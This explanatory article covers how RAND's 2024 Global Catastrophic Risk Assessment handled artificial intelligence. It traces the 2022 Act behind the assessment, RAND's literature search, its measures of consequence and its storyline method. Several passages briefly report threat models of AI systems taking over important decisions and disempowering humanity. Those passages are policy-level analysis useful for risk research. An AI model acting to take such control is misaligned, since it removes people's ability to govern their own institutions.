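# Artificial intelligence in RAND's Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment

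## The law that required the assessment and the report RAND wrote

Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues at RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, wrote *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) (the assessment) at the US government's request. It summarizes what researchers knew about six hazards that could set back or end human civilization: artificial intelligence (AI), asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 (the Act) requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on such risks (the statutory report), together with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads the federal response to disasters. The assessment was an input to the statutory report.

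The report gave AI its own chapter, alongside hazards with much longer scientific records. Willis and colleagues described AI mainly as a risk amplifier, meaning that it makes other catastrophes more likely or worse. They also wrote that AI systems might destabilize institutions or take away people's control over their own affairs. In a summary table, they called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain, which means roughly that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. They found little empirical evidence for judging it. In the same table, they put a volcanic supereruption at about once in 15,000 years and a very large asteroid impact at about once in ten million years.

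### What the Act requires

The Act became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the defence authorization law for fiscal year 2023, one of the yearly statutes that set US military policy and often include unrelated bills. Its main provisions are in sections 821 to 825 of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. The rest of that chapter is the emergency-management law Congress passed after Hurricane Katrina.

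Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Neither definition contains a number. Willis and colleagues compared them with a paper submitted to the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, whose author set a threshold of more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. They used that threshold alongside other measures because on its own it seemed to exclude gradual processes and harms other than death and economic loss.

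The second definition is narrow, which matters for AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work led to much of the academic research on the subject, defines an existential catastrophe as one that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, even if people survive it. One of his examples is a badly programmed superintelligence. A world in which everybody survives but AI systems have taken over all important decisions could therefore meet Bostrom's definition but not Congress's. It could still fall under global catastrophic risk if one agrees that civilization has suffered a setback. RAND's team read the statutory terms broadly, counting damage to well-being and to the stability of institutions as well as deaths, and including slow harms. Their example of a slow harm was the continued integration of AI into critical infrastructure, which they thought might lead to a collapse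 of civilization over a long period.

To produce the assessment, the Secretary and the FEMA Administrator must coordinate with senior designees of officials across the government. The officials listed in the U.S. Code match the other hazards fairly closely. They include the heads of the Geological Survey and NASA, the officials in charge of nuclear security and arms control, and the health department's preparedness official. None of the listed officials has AI as a main responsibility. The closest are probably the director of the White House science office, the director of the National Science Foundation and the under secretary of commerce responsible for standards and technology.

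The statutory report was due one year after enactment, on 23 December 2023, and a new one is due every ten years after that. It goes to two committees of the Senate and two of the House of Representatives. Congress listed nine matters that each report must cover:

1. expert estimates of the cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates for likelihood and for consequences;
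2. expert-informed analyses of the most concerning individual threats, again with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences, "where reasonably feasible and credible", and with the uncertainties;
3. a comprehensive list of potential threats, including very unlikely ones;
4. technical assessments and lay explanations of the risks, covering their character and the main factors behind them;
5. the factors that limit the Secretary's ability to assess the risks, and how research, resources or new authorities might overcome those limits;
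6. a forecast of whether and why the risk is likely to rise or fall significantly in the next ten years, both qualitative and quantitative;
7. proposals for better assessment of these risks in future years;
8. recommendations for legislation to support such assessment, as appropriate;
9. other matters that the Secretary, in coordination with the Administrator, thinks appropriate.

The qualifier in the second item matters most for AI because it allows the Secretary to leave out a probability for a particular threat if nobody can produce a credible one. The first item, on cumulative risk, has no such exception. Willis and colleagues kept the qualifier in their own list of tasks and described the likelihood for AI in words.

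Congress also required the Secretary to plan for the aftermath of a disaster by adding an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, which federal agencies use to coordinate their work in an emergency. The annex must contain a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophic incident: food, water, shelter, communications, sanitation, health services and public safety. Planners must assume that several levels of critical infrastructure are down, that state and local governments are equally affected or largely inoperable, and that the armed forces are fighting a war or otherwise unable to help. These requirements don't depend on the cause of the disaster, so the strategy would be much the same whether a cyberattack or an earthquake had cut off the power.

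The FEMA Administrator must lead a national exercise to test the strategy within a year after the annex is in place, and the Secretary must send Congress an after-action report within a year of the exercise. But Congress set no date for the annex, so neither deadline starts until the Secretary adds it. The Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports, and it doesn't authorize any money.

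### From S. 4488 to the enacted text

The law's sponsors first proposed something larger. Rob Portman of Ohio, the senior Republican on the committee that would consider the bill, and Gary Peters of Michigan, its Democratic chairman, introduced it in the Senate on 23 June 2022 as S. 4488. Their first draft, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (U.S. Senate, 2022), would have made the President responsible for the assessment. The President would have had 90 days to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk, chaired jointly by a representative of the President and FEMA's deputy administrator for resilience. The Director of National Intelligence would have had a seat on the committee.

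Less than two weeks later Mark Green, a Republican representative from Tennessee, proposed adding the same scheme to the House defence bill, in a text published by the House Rules Committee as *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–54* (2022). The Senate committee took up S. 4488 on 3 August, adopted a substitute from Portman and Alex Padilla of California, and approved it by voice vote. The substitute kept the interagency committee and added members to it. S. 4488 then reached the Senate's calendar but went no further, and LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* lists it as dead.

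Congress passed the text as part of the defence bill. On 11 October Peters and Portman offered a revised version as an amendment to that bill, and the Senate printed the amendment in the Congressional Record (2022). The revised version dropped the interagency committee and moved the duty from the President to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The text changed further before enactment.

| | S. 4488 as introduced, June 2022 | Amendment to the defence bill, October 2022 | Act as passed, December 2022 |
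|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the assessment | President, with an interagency committee | Secretary of Homeland Security, who "shall conduct" it | Secretary and FEMA Administrator, who "shall coordinate" it |
| Role for the Director of National Intelligence | Member of the committee | None named | None named |
| Repetition of the report | None | Every ten years | Every ten years |
| Review of intelligence collection and early-warning systems | Yes | Yes | No |
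| Forecast of changes in the risk | Next 30 years | Next 30 years | Next 10 years |
| Separate report on continuity-of-government plans | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for the civilian strategy | One year | None | None |
| Requirement that the report be unclassified | Yes, with an optional classified annex | No | No |

Most of these changes made the task smaller. A committee under the President could have drawn on the whole executive branch, while a single department has to ask other departments for help. The loss of the intelligence review matters particularly for AI, because the review would have required the government to describe what means it had, if any, of detecting danger from new technologies. Astronomers already search for dangerous asteroids, and health agencies track outbreaks.

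A late change widened the law's definition of a threat. In earlier versions, a threat qualified if it could significantly harm civilization at the global scale, destroy it, or lead to human extinction. Under the enacted definition, it is enough that a threat may lead to the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", which a hazard that works through computer systems can meet more easily.

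The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's report *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) is the fullest official account of the reasons for the law. The committee argued that although catastrophic events are unlikely and hard to foresee, the government should prepare better for them because they would do so much harm. It relied on two 2021 publications, a survey of global risks by the Global Challenges Foundation and a report by the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range forecasts for US policymakers. The Council wrote that technology both creates existential risks and helps to reduce them.

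The committee's report is imperfect evidence of what Congress meant. It appeared on 13 December 2022, ten days before the Act became law, but it describes the August version of the bill, which still included the interagency committee. It also contains very little about cost. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to have no effect on direct spending and did not estimate agencies' costs of carrying it out.

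### How "emerging technologies" came to mean AI

The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the Act. Its examples of threats are nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, collisions with asteroids or comets, and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". That last phrase was in the June bill and stayed the same in every later version.

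The sponsors did have AI in mind. In a press release about its vote, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared for Catastrophic Risks*, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee said the bill would help counter the risk of artificial intelligence. The committee's formal report mentions AI in a single sentence, as an example of a technological advance that could pose a catastrophic risk by "being abused".

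"Abused" suggests someone misusing AI, such as a terrorist who asks a model for help with a weapon. The statutory phrase is broader. "Accidental" threats include a system that does harm nobody intended, and "development" covers harm that arises before a company has released anything. The wording of the Act therefore supports studying loss of control over AI more strongly than the committee's own explanation does.

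The October package that Peters and Portman offered, as printed in the Congressional Record, also contained a separate Advancing American AI Act, on how federal agencies should list, test and expand their uses of AI. The senators could have named AI in the catastrophic-risk provisions too. A general phrase suits a law that calls for a new report every ten years, since people may be worried about a different technology by then, but the committee did not explain the choice in its report.

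Willis and colleagues at RAND had to decide which emerging technologies to cover. They said in a footnote that they would focus on AI and on synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms, and would deal with synthetic biology in the chapter on pandemics. The main text lists threats that they described as identified in the Act. In that list they replaced "emerging technologies" with "artificial intelligence" and kept the rest of the statutory phrase. Congress did not single out AI in the Act, though anyone who reads the list without the footnote will conclude that it did. The choice of AI had some support in the committee's report, where AI is the only emerging technology mentioned by name.

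The report treats synthetic biology as one of several causes of pandemics, but AI as a hazard on a level with nuclear war. RAND describes AI as dangerous chiefly because it amplifies other risks, so the report could have covered much of it in the chapters on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, as it did with engineered pathogens. The footnote gives no reason for treating the two technologies differently. One possible reason is that some of the dangers in the AI chapter, such as the gradual loss of human control, do not fit in any other chapter.

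### Authors and official status

The Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), produced the study. The organization is a federally funded research and development centre, meaning that it works under contract for a department and is supposed to give that department independent analysis. DHS's Science and Technology Directorate and FEMA requested the study together, and the directorate sponsored it.

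The report has nineteen authors. Willis and Narayanan led the project. Willis is a specialist in risk analysis who had been deputy director of RAND's homeland security division, and RAND now lists him as associate director for biosecurity research at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology (*Henry H. Willis*). Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop were responsible for AI. Nuclear war, climate change and pandemics also had two people each, while supervolcanoes had three and asteroids one. Debra Knopman and Baruch Fischhoff peer-reviewed the report. The team thanked several officials and scholars for advice, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, then at both Harvard and DHS, and Jason Matheny of RAND.

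Willis and colleagues wrote that their results "do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy". They expected their analyses to be useful in informing FEMA's response to the Act, but the Secretary remained responsible for reporting to Congress. In *Global Existential Risks*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute dated 13 November 2024, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. wrote that DHS had published the first Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment "two weeks ago". The timing matches RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), which announced the report as new on 31 October, but attributing the report to DHS gives RAND's conclusions an official standing that Willis and colleagues disclaimed.

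The deadline for the statutory report had passed about ten months earlier. Officials may have seen drafts before publication, since the authors thanked several people at DHS and FEMA for advice during the work.

### What the assessment means by AI

Willis and colleagues defined AI in two ways. In the introduction, they described it as computer systems that match or nearly match people at tasks such as seeing, recognizing speech, solving problems, making decisions and learning. In the AI chapter, they adopted a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual environments.

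The OECD definition sets no minimum level of ability. It covers both the software that chooses posts for a social media feed and a system that could outthink its makers, and the AI chapter discusses the same range. The authors warned that it is hard to generalize about AI because the risks differ so much from one use to another. A statement about "the risk from AI" in the assessment can therefore refer to ordinary products in wide use or to machines that nobody has built.

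According to the chapter, most of the recent concern comes from deep neural networks. A neural network consists of nodes that pass signals to one another over connections of different strengths, or weights, and a deep network has many layers of nodes. A large language model (LLM) is a deep network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a small unit of text. Developers can then adjust the trained model for particular purposes. The chapter's examples are BERT, Meta's Llama, GPT-4 and PaLM. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, has 175 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), and its training text contained about 233 billion unique tokens, according to the chapter. LLMs are a type of foundation model. Developers train foundation models on extensive data for general use, and the models can perform many tasks that nobody explicitly trained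 them for.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser idea, and *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* acknowledged that it has no good definition. The report used the term for systems that could "match or exceed human performance across a broad class of cognitive tasks", handle problems their creators had not anticipated, and apply what they learned in one context to another. It said that some researchers see deep learning as a significant step towards AGI, while others doubt whether LLMs bring it any closer.

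Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment classed existing systems as narrow AI, with outputs relevant to a single cognitive domain, such as classifying images. That description already fit LLMs poorly in 2024. The next page lists uses of LLMs that include suggesting a medical diagnosis, writing a blog post and detecting fraud.

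## How RAND assessed the risks and why it gave few probabilities

RAND's assessment of AI is a literature review. A team for each hazard read the published work and answered the same questions, so that policymakers could compare hazards as different as AI and supervolcanoes. Willis and colleagues ran no experiments on AI systems and did not ask a panel of experts for new estimates.

### The literature search

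The authors used only unclassified and nonsensitive sources, which exclude any secret government knowledge of, for example, another country's military AI. On 11 September 2023 they searched four scholarly databases for work in English from January 2013 onwards: the Web of Science Core Collection, the Preprint Citation Index, Scopus and Academic Search Complete. They said they were looking for peer-reviewed articles, although preprints have not yet passed peer review. They also listed three sources of grey literature, meaning reports published outside academic journals: the Policy File Index, the Homeland Security Digital Library and US government websites, which they searched through Google.

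To count as a result for AI, a paper had to match all four of these groups of terms:

| Group | Examples of matching terms |
|---|---|
| Risk | "risk" or "threat" within three words of "assess", "predict" or "prevent"; "existential risk" |
| Global catastrophe | "doomsday scenario", "human extinction", "societal collapse", "nuclear winter" |
| AI | "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "superintelligence", "ChatGPT", "robot", "cyborg" |
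| Harm | "weapon", "attack", "takeover", "deepfake", "instrumental convergence", "intelligence explosion" |

The last two terms in the table come from the theory of advanced AI. Instrumental convergence is the idea that the same means, such as acquiring resources, would be useful to systems with very different goals. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in ability as AI systems improve themselves.

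| Database | Records matching the AI and harm terms | Records matching all four groups, within the limits on date and language |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Science Core Collection | 47,532 | 88 |
| Preprint Citation Index | 10,462 | 16 |
| Scopus | 93,234 | 63 |
| Academic Search Complete | 16,799 | 21 |

The team found a total of 188 records on AI before removing duplicates. Its Web of Science search returned 88 results for AI, compared with 251 for climate change, 114 for nuclear war and 16 for supervolcanoes.

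The numbers fall so steeply mainly because a paper had to mention catastrophe to match the search. For example, a study of whether a language model helps beginners make a pathogen would match the AI and harm terms, but the search would miss it unless its title, abstract or keywords also included a phrase such as "global catastrophe". The search was therefore better at finding papers that discuss AI as a possible catastrophe than at finding the experiments those discussions depend on. In Web of Science and Scopus, the team also kept only journal articles and reviews, but machine-learning researchers publish much of their important work at conferences.

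The two authors responsible for AI evidently read well beyond these results. They discussed two documents that appeared after the search, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a summit in Britain that November. They also cited a 1989 paper on computer worms, which is much too old for the search to have covered. This wider reading improved the chapter, but the appendix on the search does not explain how they chose the rest of their evidence, list any queries for the grey literature, or give rules for selecting papers from the results. So when Willis and colleagues wrote that little empirical evidence exists on AI catastrophe, they were giving their judgement of the field, which another team could not check by rerunning the search.

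The appendix has some errors too. For Academic Search Complete, it lists a total of 112 results from separate searches for the six hazards but 309 from the combined search, which cannot find more papers than the separate searches add up to. In all four databases, the catastrophe terms include "morality" next to words such as "famine" and "death toll", probably a slip for "mortality". The asteroid query matches any word that begins with "meteor", including "meteorology". These problems make the number of results a poor guide to how much scientists have written about each hazard.

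### Common questions and pathways

For each hazard, the team asked how natural and human processes could combine to produce a catastrophe, what the consequences would be, what people had done or could do about it, and how good the evidence was. It also asked when the harm might occur and whether the risk would change over the next ten years. Each hazard chapter opens with a summary table with the same headings: the most significant consequences, the factors that influence the size of the risk, its likelihood, its timing and the quality of the evidence.

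Willis and colleagues called each way a risk might unfold a pathway. Describing a pathway step by step shows where somebody could interrupt it. They illustrated this with solar storms, which are not among the six hazards. A large storm could disable electric grids and leave people who depend on them short of food and other supplies. Engineers could protect the equipment or have it switch off automatically when a warning comes. Utilities could stockpile high-voltage transformers, which take a long time to make, and governments could store food. People can identify these options without knowing the probability of a storm, though knowing it would help them decide how much to spend.

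For AI, pandemics and climate change, the team also considered net risk, which is the risk that remains after accounting for the benefits of its source and any steps to reduce the danger. An asteroid has no benefits to set against the harm, whereas AI might help to develop vaccines or track asteroids. The AI chapter describes benefits of both kinds but gives no estimates of them or of the risk, so one cannot be subtracted from the other.

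Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment also does not say how much risk is acceptable. It uses a framework from the International Risk Governance Council, an organization that studies how institutions deal with risk. Analysts using the framework first frame a problem, then appraise it, and only later judge how serious and tolerable the risk is. The assessment mostly covers framing and appraisal. It gives reasons to worry about AI, but no test for deciding when the danger is great enough to justify, for example, a halt to development.

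### Four kinds of consequence

Willis and colleagues considered deaths an inadequate measure of catastrophe, because a risk might kill few people compared with extinction and still destroy government and social structures so thoroughly that civil society stopped working. They also drew on research into how people perceive risk, which has found that people care not only about the number of deaths but also about whether they can control a danger, how well scientists understand it and whether its effects are delayed. As the number of victims grows, each further increase changes people's feelings less, an effect the psychologist Paul Slovic has called "psychic numbing".

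The team therefore used four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | Rough number of deaths within a few years | Millions or fewer; tens of millions; hundreds of millions; billions or more |
| Ecosystem instability | Disruption of the natural systems on which people depend | Less than significant degradation; significant degradation; a shift to a fundamentally different equilibrium; destruction |
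| Societal instability | Disruption of economies and governments | Economic losses "of varying extents" and governance failures "of varying degrees" |
| Reduced human capability | Loss of important parts of well-being | Less than significant loss of some capabilities; significant loss of some; complete loss of all |

The scales for the last three categories also cover geographic extent, from regional or less to global, and duration, from months or years to centuries or more.

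Mortality is the only category with a numerical scale. The scale for societal instability has no steps, so two analysts could agree on every fact about a financial collapse and still rate it differently. In the AI chapter, RAND used the categories as labels. It wrote that AI could destabilize society or disempower people, but it did not assign a level to any AI scenario or give an order of magnitude for deaths.

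The team also decided to concentrate on the direct effects of each hazard, while acknowledging that indirect effects deserve study. This approach suits an asteroid, which does much of its damage by hitting the ground, but it suits AI badly because nearly all the important effects of a risk amplifier are indirect. Willis and colleagues wrote that AI has no inherent physical effect, but they did not explain how the focus on direct effects applied to it. In practice, the AI chapter departs from that focus, since much of the discussion is about AI's influence on nuclear war, pandemics and the environment.

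### How disempowerment came to count

The fourth category matters most for AI. It draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of the capabilities people need for a life worthy of human dignity. From that list, the RAND team chose bodily health and integrity, affiliation with other people, and control over one's environment. People could lose control of their affairs to AI systems while remaining healthy and well fed. The fourth category lets the assessment include this kind of disempowerment, which a count of deaths would miss.

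The Act's wording on existential risk covers only extinction. Willis and colleagues justified going beyond it by arguing that extinction is hard to define. Some research treats humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. Philosophers also disagree about whether humanity would continue if people uploaded their minds to computers or lost their free will to "some powerful manipulative force".

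The argument is weaker for disempowerment than for a small group of survivors. It is reasonable to ask whether "extinction" includes an outcome with only 5,000 survivors, but eight billion people who have lost control of their institutions are not extinct in any ordinary sense. The team did not need to broaden the definition of extinction, since the Act's wider category of global catastrophic risk could already cover a permanent loss of control.

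*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* calls reduced human capability the hardest of the four categories to define, and deliberately leaves it open to different theories of what it means to be human. As a result, the category has no lower limit. An algorithm that influences what people read slightly reduces their control over their environment, and a permanent takeover by AI systems removes it. The assessment gives no criterion for where between the two a catastrophe begins.

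### Confidence in collapse, extinction and recovery

Willis and colleagues also rated how well researchers understand what happens after a hazard strikes. They distinguished four outcomes: a non-catastrophic event, a catastrophe, the collapse of civilization, and extinction. For each, they asked whether humanity would recover.

The RAND team defined the collapse of civilization as a relatively rapid breakdown of society and politics, usually with many deaths, economic decline and the disintegration of government. A collapse could itself lead to extinction. For example, the survivors might be unable to deflect an asteroid, or they might still have nuclear materials or dangerous pathogens. The word "rapid" seems to conflict with the team's suggestion that integrating AI into infrastructure could lead to collapse over a long time. Both could be true if dependence on AI grows slowly and the breakdown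 comes suddenly.

The team had high confidence that extinction would be permanent and that people can recover from events that are not catastrophic. It had medium confidence in its understanding of how people recover from catastrophes, because history contains some examples. It had low confidence about everything else, including whether a given hazard would cause a collapse and whether civilization would recover from one.

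The only high confidence ratings are for statements that are close to true by definition. RAND noted in a footnote that low confidence does not mean low probability. It means that RAND reported the best current understanding but thought it could easily change. Low confidence that an AI disaster would lead to collapse therefore does not imply high confidence that it would not. These ratings apply to the general sequence of events for all hazards, and the AI chapter does not rate confidence in any of its pathways separately.

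### Why RAND did not centre on probabilities

Risk analysts often calculate a risk by multiplying an event's probability by its consequences. Willis and colleagues expected some readers to look for such figures and gave two reasons for not making them the main result.

RAND's first reason for giving few probabilities was a lack of evidence. Statisticians can estimate how often something happens if it has happened many times, or if they understand the process well enough to model it. Neither condition holds for many of the hazards. AI is entirely new as a source of catastrophe, the precedents for supervolcanoes are few and ancient, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. For very new or poorly understood risks, Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment expresses low confidence in probability estimates "derived from any source for the foreseeable future".

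This reason applies more strongly to AI than to supervolcanoes. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, so the RAND team could estimate how often they occur from the geological record. There have been no AI catastrophes to count, and the team found little rigorous modelling to use instead.

The second reason was that the hazards differ too much for one number to be useful. RAND put them in three groups. Supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets are rare natural events. Pandemics, climate change and nuclear war come from human activities that people have lived with for decades or centuries, although their character is changing. AI is the only hazard in the third group, which covers new human activities that have not yet caused a catastrophe. Because the evidence differs so much between the groups, RAND thought that comparing probabilities "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

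To illustrate RAND's reasoning, suppose one hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a billion people and another has a 1 in 10 chance of killing ten million. Each has an expected toll of one million deaths, but a planner would want to prepare for them differently and to know whether each probability came from a long series of observations or from someone's intuition. This is a reason not to use the product of probability and consequences alone, but the team could still have printed the probability, the consequences and the quality of the evidence side by side, as its summary table does for asteroids and supervolcanoes. The lack of evidence is the better reason for treating AI differently.

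Willis and colleagues also described a moral disagreement in an earlier chapter, though they did not list it as a reason for giving few probabilities. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most overall good. If 80 trillion people might live in the future, even a very small reduction in the risk of extinction has enormous value on this view. Cutting the risk by one in a million would be worth 80 million lives on average, and cutting it by one in a billion would be worth 80,000, so the result depends on a probability that nobody can measure. The political scientist Joseph Nye called this approach a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one", and other critics give priority to harms that people already suffer. Willis and colleagues wanted a method that all these readers could accept, and a ranking by expected value would have favoured the utilitarians.

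The authors expressed some judgements of likelihood in words. In the AI chapter, they called one route to nuclear war much likelier than another. They wrote that an environmental catastrophe through AI was about as likely as one that people cause without it, "which seems high as it is". They also found no compelling evidence that an AI takeover could occur within 30 years. Without numbers, readers cannot tell whether "much likelier" means twice as likely or a hundred times as likely, and later events cannot show whether the authors were well calibrated.

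### The storyline method

The team described processes and consequences instead of giving probabilities, an approach climate researchers call a storyline. A storyline follows one plausible chain of events from cause to harm. The team argued that this fits how people think about danger, since they respond more readily to events than to numbers. It also separates the better-understood steps from the poorly understood ones and helps show where to intervene. Planners can then test a policy against several storylines and revise it until it works reasonably well in all of them.

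In one of the AI chapter's nuclear scenarios, a decision-support system falsely reports that an enemy has launched missiles, and a leader believes the report and orders a nuclear response. Psychologists have studied this kind of misplaced trust for years as automation complacency, the tendency to rely on a computer and stop checking. Much less public evidence exists about whether a government would connect such a system to its nuclear forces. The storyline shows this difference in evidence, which a single probability for the whole scenario would hide. It also helps identify remedies, such as requiring confirmation from a separate source.

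The team treated the six hazards as case studies and asked the same questions about each. This allowed it to compare their causes and remedies systematically without converting everything to a common unit.

Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment does not discuss a weakness of storylines, which is that each extra step makes a story less probable. If a scenario has five steps and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence happens about 3 percent of the time. Readers often think a more detailed story is more probable because it is easier to imagine. A list of storylines also gives no guidance on which to deal with first. An agency with a limited budget still has to choose, and if nobody gives it probabilities, its officials will use their own without writing them down.

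### "Aleatory" and "epistemic"

Two technical terms could confuse readers who compare the assessment with other work on risk. In standard usage, aleatory uncertainty comes from chance and remains however much one learns, like the uncertainty about the next roll of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it. For example, someone who does not know whether a die is loaded could find out by rolling it many times.

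Willis and colleagues used the words in nearly the opposite way. They called uncertainty aleatory when the facts are known or knowable, so that research can provide the missing evidence. They called it epistemic when the facts are unknown and unknowable, and gave the probability of nuclear war as an example. They added that research can sometimes turn epistemic uncertainty into aleatory.

| | Standard usage | Usage in RAND's assessment |
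|---|---|---|
| Aleatory | Chance variation, which more knowledge cannot remove | Uncertainty about things that are known or knowable, which research can reduce or describe |
| Epistemic | Lack of knowledge, which research can reduce | Uncertainty about things that are unknown and unknowable, at least until research makes them knowable |

The reversal is only partial, because the report's aleatory category still includes describing how outcomes vary, as the standard one does. But it could mislead readers about AI, where much of the uncertainty concerns things researchers can investigate, such as what a system can do and whether its safeguards work. If a specialist called this uncertainty epistemic, meaning that more research should help, a reader who had learned the word from the RAND report would think the facts were unknowable.

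The authors avoided the problem in the AI chapter by using the term deep uncertainty. Their definition comes from a book that Robert Lempert, one of the assessment's authors, wrote with two colleagues. The term covers situations in which people do not know, or do not agree on, the right model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. All three are in dispute for AI. Willis and colleagues also recognized a more extreme condition, in which analysts cannot identify the possible outcomes.

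### What Congress asked for and what RAND delivered

RAND had no legal duty to meet the Act's requirements, and the Secretary could have added anything the assessment lacked to the statutory report. The comparison still shows how far it could have served as that report. The first column follows the order of the U.S. Code.

| What Congress asked for | What RAND delivered | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|
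| Expert estimates of cumulative risk over 30 years, with likelihood and consequences separate | No cumulative estimate | No |
| Analysis of the most concerning threats, with separate estimates "where reasonably feasible and credible" | A chapter on each of six hazards; numbers for some, words for AI | Yes, because of the qualifier |
| A comprehensive list of potential threats, including very unlikely ones | Six hazards, with scenarios for each | No |
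| Technical assessments and lay explanations | Hazard chapters, summary tables and a glossary | Yes |
| Limits on the Secretary's ability to assess the risks, and how to overcome them | Gaps in the evidence and a proposed research programme, but no recommendation on new legal authorities | Partly |
| A ten-year forecast, qualitative and quantitative | The direction of change for each hazard, with reasons; no quantity for AI | Partly |
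| Proposals for better assessment in future | Broader measures of consequences, coordinated research and planning with scenarios | Yes, in general terms |
| Recommendations for legislation, as appropriate | None | No, but Congress left this to judgement |
| Other matters that the Secretary thinks appropriate | Options for reducing each risk | Optional |

The comprehensive list of threats may be missing because Willis and colleagues misread the Act. They wrote that it had "narrowly identified" the six hazards, but the U.S. Code calls them "examples". When the team set out its tasks, it replaced the comprehensive list with a list of scenarios for the hazards it had already chosen, which left out any emerging technology other than AI and synthetic biology. The team did acknowledge that other catastrophic risks exist or could emerge, and recommended that governments keep looking for them.

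The missing cumulative estimate matters more because Congress allowed no exception to that requirement. RAND said it undertook its tasks to provide the input FEMA requested, so leaving out the estimate may have been FEMA's decision as much as RAND's.

RAND's researchers could not have calculated an overall probability of catastrophe by combining their own results. If the hazards were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be one minus the product of the chances of avoiding each. The assessment's figures imply about a 0.2 percent chance of a supereruption within 30 years and about a 0.0003 percent chance of a very large asteroid impact. The estimates it collected for nuclear war range from negligible to more than 80 percent for this century. The total would therefore depend almost entirely on which nuclear estimate one chose and on a figure for AI, which the assessment lacks.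 The hazards are also not independent. AI could amplify the risks of nuclear war and pandemics, so a separate figure for AI would count part of those risks twice.

### The case for asking experts

An obvious objection to RAND's method is that the team could have run an expert elicitation, a method designed for cases where data are scarce. Congress asked for "expert estimates" rather than a calculation, and experts can judge the overall risk without adding up separate risks. The U.S. Code also tells the Secretary to consult regularly with experts on every hazard it names, including emerging technologies.

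In a typical elicitation, the organizers write questions precise enough to have definite answers and choose experts with different views. They ask each expert for a probability or a range, and the reasons for it. The experts then see one another's arguments and may revise their answers. The organizers can report both the average and the spread, which shows how much the experts disagree. RAND researchers developed one of the best-known elicitation methods, the Delphi method, in the years after the Second World War.

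Willis and colleagues anticipated the objection. They accepted that structured elicitation can help when experts lack the data to calculate a probability directly, but thought that it "would likely fall short" for very new or very poorly understood risks, and they would have had low confidence in the results. They did report several surveys of opinion about AI catastrophe as evidence of what researchers believe.

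There are good reasons to give few probabilities for these risks. Experts estimate probabilities best when they get regular feedback, as weather forecasters do, but nobody gets such feedback on estimates of the end of civilization. If experts disagree about how AI could cause a catastrophe, an average of their answers may not represent any coherent view. Estimates for nuclear war vary widely even after decades of study, which suggests that experts would agree little about AI. Officials and journalists might also quote a number from a government-sponsored report without its caveats.

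Low confidence in an estimate is a reason to label it clearly, and RAND's team had a scale for doing so. The team rated most of its understanding of collapse and recovery as low-confidence but reported it anyway, reasoning that the best current view is worth stating if readers know it may change. It did not explain why probabilities from experts should be treated more strictly. A wide range of answers would also have been legitimate, because Congress had asked for the uncertainties in the analyses of individual threats.

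The team could have combined the two methods by asking experts about the individual steps of a storyline. The experts might estimate, for instance, how likely a nuclear-armed state is to use AI in its early-warning system within five years, and then how likely a false alarm would be to reach a leader unchecked. Some of these questions would be settled before the next statutory report is due, which would help show whose judgement to trust. The final steps, from a first disaster to the collapse of civilization, would remain as uncertain as before.

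## Experiments and case reports on AI as an amplifier of other risks

RAND described AI as a risk amplifier because it has no physical effect of its own. Willis and colleagues compared it to petrol poured on a fire. In their account, AI leads to catastrophe through some other hazard, either because malicious people use it to cause a disaster or because a system with influence over something important acts in ways people did not want. This view is now common in policy writing. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book from the Federation of American Scientists, lists cyberattacks, synthetic media and the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the existing risks that AI makes worse.

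AI amplifies a risk if the risk is greater with AI than without it. A report of an AI system doing something alarming is weak evidence of this, since the same harm might have happened anyway. A better test is to give AI to some people but not others and compare the results. Researchers have done this several times for tasks related to biological weapons, but nobody can do it for nuclear war.

Some of the AI chapter's examples do not fit the division into misuse and failure. Training an AI model uses electricity, which can add to carbon emissions even if the model works perfectly and nobody misuses it. An AI system that helps a military find its enemy's hidden nuclear forces could make war more likely by working as its designers intended.

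### Five contributing factors

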